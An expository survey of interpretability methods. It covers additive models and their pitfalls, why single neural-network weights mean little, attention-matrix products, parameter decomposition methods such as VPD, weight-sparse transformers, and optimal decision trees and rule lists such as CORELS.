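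*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) describes three ways to fit the curves. The oldest, backfitting, takes one feature at a time, subtracts the current contributions of all the others from the target, and fits a smooth curve to what remains. It repeats this for every feature until the curves stop changing. The second builds each curve from many small decision trees, which gradually correct the model's remaining errors. The third, used in neural additive models, gives each feature a small neural network and trains all the networks together.

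The fitting method affects what the curves can show. Splines, which are smooth curves, are easy to read but may blur a sudden jump, such as a change in treatment at age 65. Trees can capture the jump. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) notes that the developer controls how much a spline can bend by choosing the number of basis functions (the simple pieces that make up the curve) and a penalty on roughness. A bump in a curve may therefore disappear under a different setting.

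To read a curve, one compares its height at two values of the feature. If the age curve in a model of log-odds is at −0.3 for age 50 and +0.39 for age 70, the difference of 0.69 means that the model gives a 70-year-old twice the odds of an otherwise identical 50-year-old. A common measure of a feature's overall importance is the curve's average distance from its mean over the training data, so a steep section that covers few people adds little to the measure.

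The warnings about coefficients also apply to curves. In the example with s and d, an additive model would learn f₁(x₁) = x₁ and f₂(x₂) = −x₂, so the suppressor's curve would slope clearly downward.

### Pairwise terms

An additive model cannot represent one feature changing the effect of another, so developers often add terms for pairs of features:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

A reader can view each pairwise term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing the contribution. A model with m features has m(m − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 435 for 30 features. One common method fits the single curves first and then adds the pairs that most reduce the remaining error. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that neural additive models that included every pair ran out of memory above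 100 features. Their version selects a limited number of features and pairs during training, which also leaves fewer graphs to inspect.

Pairwise terms make the single curves harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues give the function

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

in which both single curves slope downwards. But when both features rise from 1 to 2, the output rises from 0.8 to 1.6. If the two features usually rise together, someone who looked only at the single curves would get the direction of the effect wrong.

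### The pneumonia model

The best-known use of additive models is in predicting deaths from pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of models to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A rule-based model learned the pattern that Lipton cites, predicting a lower risk for patients with asthma because they had received more aggressive treatment. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it with patients because it might have learned the same pattern and others like it that nobody would notice.

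In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to the pneumonia data. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, but now anyone could see this in the model, and a doctor could ask for the term to be removed. Later tools such as *GAM Changer* (2021) let people edit the curves interactively.

The graph showed the pattern, but recognising it as dangerous and working out its cause took medical knowledge. Setting the asthma term to 0 removes the pattern and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If a developer instead deletes the feature and retrains the model, the curves for related conditions may absorb part of the effect, where it would be harder to spot.

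### Different curves for the same model

An additive model's predictions may not determine its curves. The simplest reason is that the model adds its curves together, so raising one by 5 and lowering another by 5 changes no prediction. Developers usually prevent this by requiring each curve to average 0 over the data and putting the overall level in β₀.

Related features cause a more serious problem called concurvity, which occurs when some curve of one feature nearly equals a sum of curves of the others. Suppose a lender's model uses both income and income tax, and the tax is a known function T of income. Adding 3 × T(income) to the income curve and subtracting 3 × tax from the tax curve leaves every applicant's score unchanged, but it changes both curves and may reverse the slope of either. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the part that moves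 between the curves as an artefact with no causal or statistical meaning. Zhang and colleagues warn that very flexible curves, such as neural networks, make the problem worse because they can approximate each other more easily.

If the features are independent, the curves of a purely additive model are unique apart from constants. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) uses this to check convergence. If two fitting methods give differently shaped curves where there is plenty of data, at least one has not converged. When features are strongly related, the curves may differ even if both methods have converged.

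One remedy is to add a penalty during training for correlation between the curves' contributions. Zhang and colleagues note that when two features are identical, the penalised model uses only one of them, chosen arbitrarily. When they trained models with this penalty on data from the min(x₁, x₂) function, the curves became less correlated but still depended on each other nonlinearly. Another remedy is to force one curve to be unrelated to the other features. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* shows that this removes the artefact but also any real effect that the curve's feature has through those other features.

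Adding up the curves of related features can help with interpretation. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) gives an artificial example with two nearly identical features whose curves are almost mirror images. Both features look equally important on their own, but their contributions largely cancel out in most cases. In the lender's model, the combined contribution of income and tax is the same no matter how the two curves divide it.

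Effects can also move between single and pairwise terms. Suppose that a hospital's alert score rises by 1 only when a patient has both a fever and a cough, so that the score is fever × cough, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. One way to write this is as a pairwise term with no single effects. If half of all patients have each symptom, independently, another is

score = 1/4 + ½(fever − ½) + ½(cough − ½) + (fever − ½)(cough − ½)

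which gives exactly the same scores. In the first version neither symptom has an effect of its own, and in the second each adds ½.

The usual constraint requires every pairwise term to average 0 over each of its features. This selects the second version and leaves as much as possible in the single curves. But these averages depend on the patients. If only 10 per cent have a cough, the same constraint gives fever an effect of 0.1 instead of 0.5, although the rule that produces the score has not changed. A single curve from a model with pairwise terms therefore describes an average over a particular population and may not apply to another hospital.

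### Explanations that are hard to compute

Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) prove in *Additive Models Explained* that explanations of additive models are often hard to calculate, even though the models look simple. For several kinds of explanation, they examine whether an algorithm can always find one in a time that grows reasonably with the size of the model. The table shows some of their results, where "hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong.

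| What the reader wants | Few possible values per feature | Continuous features, splines | Continuous features, neural networks or boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient reason for a decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Fewest features to change for a different decision | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for the score | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| Shapley values for the decision | Hard | Hard | Hard |
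| Whether a feature can ever change a decision | Hard | Easy | Hard |

The easy cases rely on the features contributing separately to the score. For example, the lender's applicant with no late payment, low debt and long employment has a score of −1. A late payment would add 2, and high debt or short employment would add 1 each. To find the smallest sufficient reason, an algorithm first fixes the feature whose change could raise the score most, which is the clean payment record. Changing the other two can then raise the score only to 1, below the threshold of 2, so the clean record is enough by itself to guarantee the decision.

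This method requires the highest and lowest point of every curve. The algorithm can calculate them directly for a spline, and it can try every value of a feature that has only a few. A neural network's curve may have a narrow spike almost anywhere, even with only one input, and finding it can take impractically long. Checking the curve at regular intervals usually gives a good estimate but no guarantee.

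Shapley values are easy to compute for the score if the features are independent, because each one is the value of the feature's curve minus the curve's average. But a decision depends on whether the total score crosses a threshold, so the features' contributions can't be computed separately, and the calculation amounts to counting how many combinations of feature values fall on each side.

These results concern the worst case, and a model with ten features may cause no trouble in practice. Bassan and colleagues suggest dividing each feature into a few ranges before training, which moves a model into the first column of the table. They also suggest rounding the coefficients to limited precision. With both changes, Shapley values for decisions become feasible to compute too.

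## Weights of neural networks

A weight in a neural network usually connects two activations, unlike a coefficient in a linear model. Even someone who knows what both activations represent can learn little from the weight alone.

### Why a single weight means so little

Consider a small network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + 3x₂)

output = 4h₁ − h₂

Swapping the two neurons, together with all their weights, changes no output. A layer of 3,072 neurons has 3,072! possible orders, so a weight into "neuron 12" of one trained network has no natural counterpart in another. Rescaling a neuron makes no difference either. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 gives

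h₁ = ReLU(20x₁ − 10x₂)

output = 0.4h₁ − h₂

and the same outputs as before, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z). The weight on x₁ could be 2, 20 or 0.02. Many transformers use a smoother function than ReLU, called GELU, which does not allow this rescaling, but the order of their neurons is still arbitrary.

The product of the weights along a path can be interpretable even when the individual weights are not. The rescaling doesn't change this product, since 2 × 4 and 20 × 0.4 are both 8. When the first neuron is active, raising x₁ by one raises the output by 8 through that neuron.

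Superposition adds another difficulty. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the first neuron's value is x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃. A weight of 2 applied to that value in a later layer contributes 2 when only the first feature is present, and −1 when only the second or third is present. Increasing the weight to strengthen the response to the first feature would also change the response to the other two.

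### What products of attention matrices show

Attention layers are a good place to read products. Such a layer contains several heads, and each head has four weight matrices. The head multiplies the residual-stream vector x at each position by W_Q to get a query, by W_K to get a key and by W_V to get a value. The attention score that position s gives to an earlier position t is the dot product of a query and a key:

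score = (W_Q xₛ) · (W_K xₜ) = xₛᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xₜ

The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1, which form the attention pattern. The head averages the values, weighted by these proportions, then multiplies the average by W_O and adds the product to the residual stream.

An attention head's scores depend on the query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through their product W_QᵀW_K. The entries of each matrix are arbitrary, because doubling every query and halving every key leaves the scores unchanged, as does rotating both in the same way. Similarly, the product W_O W_V determines what the head adds to the residual stream once it attends to a position.

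Interpreting the products requires knowing which directions represent which features. If a, b and c are the directions for "is", "it" and "they", then aᵀ W_QᵀW_K b is the attention score from "is" to an earlier "it". If that score is 3 and the score for "they" is 1, the head attends to "it" e² ≈ 7.4 times as much as to "they", other things being equal. The exponent is 2 because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. W_O W_V b is the vector that the head adds after attending to "it", and researchers can compare this vector with the directions of other features.

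Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their positions, so the query-key product changes with the distance between them. When several heads share one behaviour, no single head's product contains all of it. If the residual stream has 768 dimensions, a query-key product has almost 590,000 entries, with nothing to show which of them belong together.

### A matrix as a sum of simple pieces

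Parameter decomposition tries to find the parts that belong together. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ

A subcomponent takes the dot product of its input with one direction, v, and outputs a second direction, u, scaled by the result. It therefore responds only to the part of the input along v, and its output always lies along u.

Many different sums give the same matrix. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) equals both

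(3, 1)(1, 0)ᵀ + (1, 3)(0, 1)ᵀ

and

2 × (1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ + (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ

If the inputs that reach this matrix are always multiples of (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input needs one subcomponent from the upper sum or two from the lower sum. If they are multiples of (1, 1) or (1, −1), each needs two from the upper sum or one from the lower sum. Which sum better describes the network's computation cannot be determined from the weights alone, so the method tries to choose subcomponents so that the network needs as few of them as possible on each real input. A matrix may have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

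Braun and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition. Each component was a full set of the network's parameters, so a hundred components took a hundred times the network's memory. They used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, and kept a fixed number that the researcher had to guess in advance. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced the large components with rank-one subcomponents, and the gradient estimates with a direct test of whether the network can do without each subcomponent. They tried the method only on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew, and it recovered those mechanisms.

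Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test stricter and applied it to a complete small language model. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It works as follows:

1. An auxiliary network predicts the importance g of each subcomponent at each position in the text. An importance of 0 means that the model can do without the subcomponent there, and 1 means that it cannot.
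2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number m = g + (1 − g)r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, for example, the subcomponent runs at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 of its full strength. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always runs at full strength.
3. The model runs with these weakened matrices, and the method measures how far its predictions move from the original ones.
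4. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the auxiliary network to keep the predictions the same with as little total importance as possible.

The values of r vary because removing every unimportant subcomponent at once is too weak a test. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both would look unimportant even though the output depends on each of them. If r varies separately for each subcomponent, some runs will weaken one more than the other and reveal the dependence.

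The 2025 method chose r at random. With thousands of subcomponents, random values rarely produce the most harmful combination, because most of the small errors cancel out. VPD therefore also searches for harmful values by repeatedly adjusting r in the direction that most increases the change in the predictions. Its full training loss is a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalises | What could happen without it |
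|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changed predictions under the most harmful r found | Harmful combinations go unnoticed |
| Random reconstruction | Changed predictions under random r | The decomposition is tested only on extreme cases |
| Importance | The total of the importances | Every subcomponent gets an importance of 1 |
| Frequency | Importance in subcomponents that are important often | Unrelated computations share a subcomponent |
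| Remainder | The difference between W and the sum of its subcomponents | The subcomponents drift away from the weights |

The frequency term multiplies a subcomponent's importance by log₂(1 + n), where n is its total importance over a batch of text. Suppose two unrelated computations produce the same direction u, and each is needed at 100 positions, never together. A single subcomponent u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ could perform both, and the total importance would be 200 whether they were merged or separate. But the frequency penalty would be 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530 for the merged subcomponent and 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332 for separate subcomponents uv₁ᵀ and uv₂ᵀ, so training favours the split. Training does not always achieve this split, and Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of subcomponents with two unrelated roles, one when the input pointed along v and one when it pointed the opposite way.

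### A decomposed language model

Their test model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They divided its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back, into 38,912 subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were ever noticeably important, and an average of 205 had an importance above 0 at each position.

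The model's loss on new text shows how much of its ability the subcomponents retain. Bushnaq and colleagues also looked up when the original model had reached the same loss during training.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of original training that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
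| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the 205 subcomponents perform only as well as a model that had completed an eighth of its training, since the last stretch of training improves a model only slightly. An earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million features did about as badly when it replaced one layer of GPT-4, with performance equivalent to 10 per cent of the training, though the two models are too different for a close comparison.

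The adversarial results are worse. After the search for harmful values of r had run for 20 steps, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, by which point the predictions bore no relation to the original ones. The subcomponents classified as unimportant therefore cannot be weakened in every combination without changing the predictions, although the method is meant to make this possible. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, because a long enough search can probably break even a correct decomposition by adding up many tiny errors that never occur together in practice. This is reasonable, but it leaves open how many steps a good decomposition should withstand.

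The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder's features once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. They measured this with an intruder test, in which a language model had to spot the one text among five on which a subcomponent was not important. VPD also reconstructed the model better than transcoders did for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both on the same objectives.

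VPD did not divide the model more finely when given more subcomponents, so it avoided the equivalent of feature splitting. It used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents across an eightfold range of sizes, while the number of features in use in transcoders grew almost in proportion to their size. The number of subcomponents in use therefore depends less on the researcher's choices, but the subcomponents themselves still vary between runs. When the researchers decomposed the same model from two random starting points and paired the most similar subcomponents, the average cosine between matching directions was only about 0.5, much higher than for random directions but well below the 1 that identical directions would give.

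### Attention behaviour across heads

Decomposing W_Q and W_K also splits the query-key product into pairs:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σ v_c (u_c · u_d) v_dᵀ

Here c runs over the query subcomponents and d over the key subcomponents. The product u_c · u_d measures how strongly a pair interacts within a head, before any adjustment for distance. In the second layer, for example, one query subcomponent is active on forms of "to be" and one key subcomponent on the word "it", and together they detect phrases such as "it is".

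The same method explains a behaviour spread across several attention heads. Many language models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and in this model several other heads do so to a lesser extent. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both active on over 96 per cent of tokens, that interact strongly at short distances and weakly or negatively at long ones in several heads. This was the only query subcomponent whose ablation greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores eliminated that attention in every head where it had been substantial. Someone studying the heads one at a time would have found several partial versions of the behaviour and could have missed their common source.

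As a proof of concept, the researchers also edited the model's parameters by hand to change how it predicts emotions.

### Decomposing part of a model

A full decomposition takes a lot of computation, even for this small model. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decompose only the parts that a model uses on a chosen set of texts.

Running the ordinary method on those texts alone does not work well. If every chosen input is a multiple of (1, 0), the directions (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −7) all have the same dot product with it, so the inputs do not determine which direction the subcomponent should have. A wrong choice does no harm on the chosen texts but has unpredictable effects on all others. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore train on ordinary text as well. They also give each matrix a catch-all component containing whatever the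 subcomponents leave out. This component always runs at full strength on ordinary text, but the adversarial search can weaken it on the chosen texts, so the subcomponents have to account for the predictions there on their own.

Researchers extracted the part of a four-layer language model that handles CSS, a language for laying out web pages, using about 7 per cent of the computation needed to decompose the whole model. A model made only of the resulting 1,638 subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. It failed on every other language, with a divergence of at least 2, and for English text it mostly predicted "the".

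Their strictest test used a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. The model had memorised two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In each of two places in the model, the researchers found one subcomponent specific to each phrase. They kept each subcomponent's input direction v, swapped the output directions u, and rescaled them. As they had predicted, the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. They tried the swap on only these two pairs, so they did not pick a success from many attempts, and the subcomponents had not been optimised for it during training. This is good evidence that the subcomponents correspond to separate parts of the computation. But Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that short memorised phrases are an easy case,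 and that if a model has several redundant ways of doing something, the catch-all component may hide some of them.

Cao and colleagues instead tie each subcomponent to a learned feature. A shared encoder, much like that of a sparse autoencoder, determines which features are active, and each feature switches one subcomponent on or off. Training compares the summed output of the active subcomponents with the weight matrix's output, so the error signal does not have to pass through all the later layers. This made the method practical for larger models. They applied it to one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. In an intruder test where guessing would score 0.20, their subcomponents scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. VPD scored 0.37, 0.20 and 0.22, no better than chance on the two larger models.

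The comparison may be unfair to VPD, since Cao and colleagues, who developed a competing method, ran it on single matrices, whereas its designers had tuned it for decomposing an entire model. VPD also includes training terms that make the subcomponents add up to the original weights and withstand partial ablation. Cao and colleagues left these out of their own method because including them brought mixed or worse results. Without those terms, the subcomponents could reproduce a matrix's outputs without being parts of the matrix, as a transcoder can. Cao and colleagues offer some evidence against this. When they subtracted a pair of subcomponents from the real weights of GPT-2 small, a previously identified attention pattern became much weaker. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the subcomponents linked to a feature was 6.7 times as specific to that feature as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times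 for VPD.

### Training with most weights at zero

A developer can train a network to have less tangled weights from the start, rather than untangling them after training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They allowed all the weights to be nonzero at first, then gradually lowered the number allowed until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

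Training that pushes most weights to zero makes the remaining weights easier to interpret, because each neuron has only a few connections. Reordering or rescaling the neurons can still leave the network's outputs unchanged, so a weight's exact size is no more meaningful than in a network without these zeros. But mixing several neurons together would generally make zero weights nonzero, so this training discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

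To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit (a set of neurons and other units, with the connections between them) that could still do the task when every other unit was held at its average activation. They compared sparse models with dense models (models with no such limit) that predicted code equally well. At the same level of task performance, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

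The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This method can miscount, because one opening bracket in 5 tokens gives the same average as two in 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it close a flat list with two brackets. Both predictions were right for the complete model, and long lists also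 misled dense models of similar ability. These successful predictions of new errors support the explanation much more strongly than the circuit's size does. But this was one of three circuits that the researchers chose because they looked simple, and explaining each by hand took about a day.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing, in training and in use, as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights gives both smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

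They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker in a second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon.

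### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit that performs a task may not be the one that the model uses. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. It then tested the circuit search on a nonsense task, following a sentence about a male name with "is" and one about a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 units.

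In another test, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". The two names always differed in gender while Drori searched for circuits, so a circuit could find the right word by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second's. When both names had the same gender, the complete model gave the right word a probability of 81 per cent on average, so it cannot simply have been using the opposite of the second name's gender. But many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that did this and failed when the names had the same gender.

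A search that can delete thousands of units may find deletions whose effects happen to cancel, or leave a unit with a different role from the one it has in the complete model. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition told Drori that his team had seen similar problems, and recommended random or adversarial ablation instead of complete deletion. Drori may have made the problem worse by setting deleted units to zero instead of their average activation, which gave smaller but possibly less faithful circuits. He concludes that the search is flawed, not that sparse training is a mistake. The bracket circuit is less open to this criticism because predictions based on it held for the complete model.

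### Descriptions of individual weights

If the weights of a sparse model are easier to interpret, we should be able to describe them individually on ordinary text rather than for a chosen task. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) tests this with an automated procedure on two sparse and two dense models.

The procedure sets one weight to zero and records where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model looks at those places and writes a short rule in code for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers keep the weight at zero except where the rule applies, and measure what share of the damage this undoes. They call this share the recovery, r. They then do the opposite, restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply, which gives the inverse, v. The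 score is

score = min(r, 1 − v)

The rule about "import" and "from" recovers 100 per cent of the damage and its inverse recovers none, so the rule identifies almost exactly where that weight matters. A rule that applied to a random 40 per cent of the text would recover about 40 per cent of the damage and its inverse would recover the rest, for a score of 0.4. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text.

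In a single check on text that the language model had not seen, the study found that 17 to 35 per cent of nonzero weights were interpretable in the sparse models, compared with 5 to 9 per cent in the dense ones. Some of these weights had passed by luck, so the researchers scored each weight again on ten separate samples of text and kept only those that reliably scored higher than an uninterpretable weight would. A sizeable share of weights in the sparse models passed this stricter test, but almost none in the dense models did.

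The difference between sparse and dense models is more reliable than the exact percentages. Using another language model to write the rules changed the percentages by up to 30 points, but the order of the models stayed the same. The rules are also limited to nearby tokens. For one weight, which helps to stop the model from closing a string too early, the best rule scored −0.98 when it could refer only to the current token and 0.83 when it could also refer to the previous eight. Weights that depend on meaning or on distant context may therefore have simple descriptions that the procedure cannot express.

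A good rule shows when a weight matters but not what it does. Reading the weights can still reveal things that a neuron's activation does not show. One neuron in a sparse model is active on verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its incoming weights increase its activation on those verbs, while others reduce it on "thought" and "believed". The activation is the sum of these contributions, so it does not show that the network is actively separating two similar groups of verbs.

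### The distance to the largest models

All of this work concerns small models or small parts of larger ones. The four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has 67 million parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion, about 2,600 times as many. Cao and colleagues decomposed only one matrix of the 8-billion-parameter model. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that fully decomposing a leading model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the result against.

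Gao and colleagues think that sparse networks with scattered zero weights are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones, so they do not expect anyone to train a leading model this way. They hope instead to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3 and look for patterns that also occur in dense models, or to connect a sparse model to a leading one for a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception. They also accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

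## Models made of rules

Some models consist of rules from the start, so there are no weights to interpret. Anyone who knows the input features can check whether a rule applies to a case. But most of these models contain many rules, and what each one means depends on what the model does when several apply at once.

### Four ways to combine rules

A decision tree is a branching set of questions about a case. Each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. Each path from the first question to a leaf amounts to a rule. Every case follows exactly one path, so two rules never apply to the same case.

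When several rules in an ordered rule list apply, the first one determines the output. An unordered rule set has no such priority, so the developer needs a way to break ties when the rules that apply have different outputs. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) mentions using the most accurate rule or taking a majority vote. If no rule applies, the model returns a default output. Some rule sets avoid ties because all their rules have the same output and every other case gets the default.

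A weighted rule ensemble gives each rule a number and adds up the numbers of the rules that apply. The lender's scoring formula is a simple example in which each rule has only one condition. The same lending model can take all four forms.

| Kind of model | The lending model in this form | What decides the output |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Late payment? If not, accept. If so, high debt? If so, refuse. If not, long employment? If so, accept; if not, refuse. | The one path that the applicant follows |
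| Ordered list | No late payment: accept. Otherwise, high debt: refuse. Otherwise, long employment: accept. Otherwise: refuse. | The first rule that applies |
| Unordered set | Late payment and high debt: refuse. Late payment and short employment: refuse. Default: accept. | Any rule that applies, or else the default |
| Weighted ensemble | Late payment: +2. High debt: +1. Long employment: −1. Refuse at 2 or more. | The sum of all the rules that apply |

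Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues point out in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) that every rule list is a decision tree and every tree can be rewritten as a list. Either can also be rewritten as a rule set, though the new version may be much longer.

### Growing a tree greedily

The classic algorithms for building trees, such as CART and C4.5, are greedy. They start with all the training cases and choose the question that best separates the classes at that step. They then repeat this within each resulting group, and finally prune branches that contribute little. They never test whether a different first question would have led to a better tree.

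Suppose that a machine fails exactly when one of its two switches is on and the other is off, and that each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Half of all records are failures, and this proportion doesn't depend on the position of either switch alone. Testing one switch therefore doesn't improve a greedy algorithm's predictions, although testing both would predict every failure. The algorithm may start instead with an irrelevant feature that happens to fit the training data slightly better.

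Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, object that greedy methods also don't indicate how far a tree is from the best possible one. Their alternative, GOSDT, searches for the best tree directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) compares GOSDT with CART, a greedy method, on a standard test dataset, Monk 2. CART built a tree with 16 leaves, and GOSDT built one with 9.

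### Searching for the best list or tree

An optimal search needs a definition of "best". Angelino and colleagues' algorithm for rule lists, CORELS, minimises

R = error + λK

where the error is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong and K is the number of rules, not counting the default. If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than one percentage point. GOSDT uses the same formula for trees but counts leaves instead of rules, and it can replace the error with other measures, such as one that gives both classes equal importance.

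It would take far too long to try every list. With 122 candidate conditions, there are about 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 211 million of four. CORELS builds lists from the top down and discards many of them before they are complete. For the first K rules of an unfinished list it calculates

b = (share of all training cases that these rules get wrong) + λK

Rules added later cannot correct these errors, because the earlier rules have already decided those cases. So every list that begins this way has an R of at least b. Suppose the best list so far has three rules and an error of 30 per cent, which gives R = 0.33 when λ = 0.01. If another list begins with two rules that get 32 per cent of all cases wrong, b is 0.34, and CORELS can discard every list that begins with those two rules.

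Several other shortcuts follow from the formula. A list with no rules, only a default, is wrong at most half the time, so the best list cannot have more than 1/(2λ) rules, or 50 in this example. Each of its rules must also decide at least a fraction λ of the cases, because a rule cannot correct errors in cases it does not decide. Two beginnings with the same rules in different orders leave the same cases undecided, so CORELS extends only the more accurate one.

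When no candidates remain, the algorithm has proved that its list is the best. On datasets with thousands of cases, CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and completed the proof in about 10 minutes. The proof applies only to lists built from the given candidate conditions, the chosen λ, and accuracy on the training data.

Trees are harder because both answers to a question can lead to further questions. GOSDT identifies each branch by the training cases that reach it, so if two series of questions lead to the same cases, it solves that branch only once. For a numerical feature, it considers a threshold between every two neighbouring values in the data. Some other methods skip thresholds between neighbouring cases of the same class. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset for which skipping these thresholds lowers the accuracy of the best tree from 93.5 to 92.2 per cent.

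Finding the best tree is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. *Interpretable Machine Learning* reported in 2021 that the best methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes/no features in about 10 minutes, if the tree was small. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) sped up GOSDT with guesses based on a more complex model. On recidivism and credit data, the faster version reached the same accuracy sooner than a commercial tool for optimal trees. The tool's larger trees also tended to overfit, gaining accuracy on the training data but not on new cases.

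### A published rule list

Angelino and colleagues used CORELS to predict which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would face a new criminal charge within two years. They had records of 6,907 people who had received a score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to assess this risk. They trained and tested CORELS on ten different divisions of the data, and the following list is typical of seven of them:

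1. Aged 18 to 20 and male: yes.
2. Otherwise, aged 21 or 22 with two or three previous offences: yes.
3. Otherwise, more than three previous offences: yes.
4. Otherwise: no.

The other three lists add a similar rule for people aged 23 to 25. On average, the lists were right for 66.5 per cent of new cases, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS, a difference well within the variation between the ten tests. Always answering "no" would have been right about 54 per cent of the time. To compare them, the researchers had to reduce COMPAS's ten-point scale to yes or no, so the results do not show whether COMPAS distinguishes degrees of risk better than the lists do.

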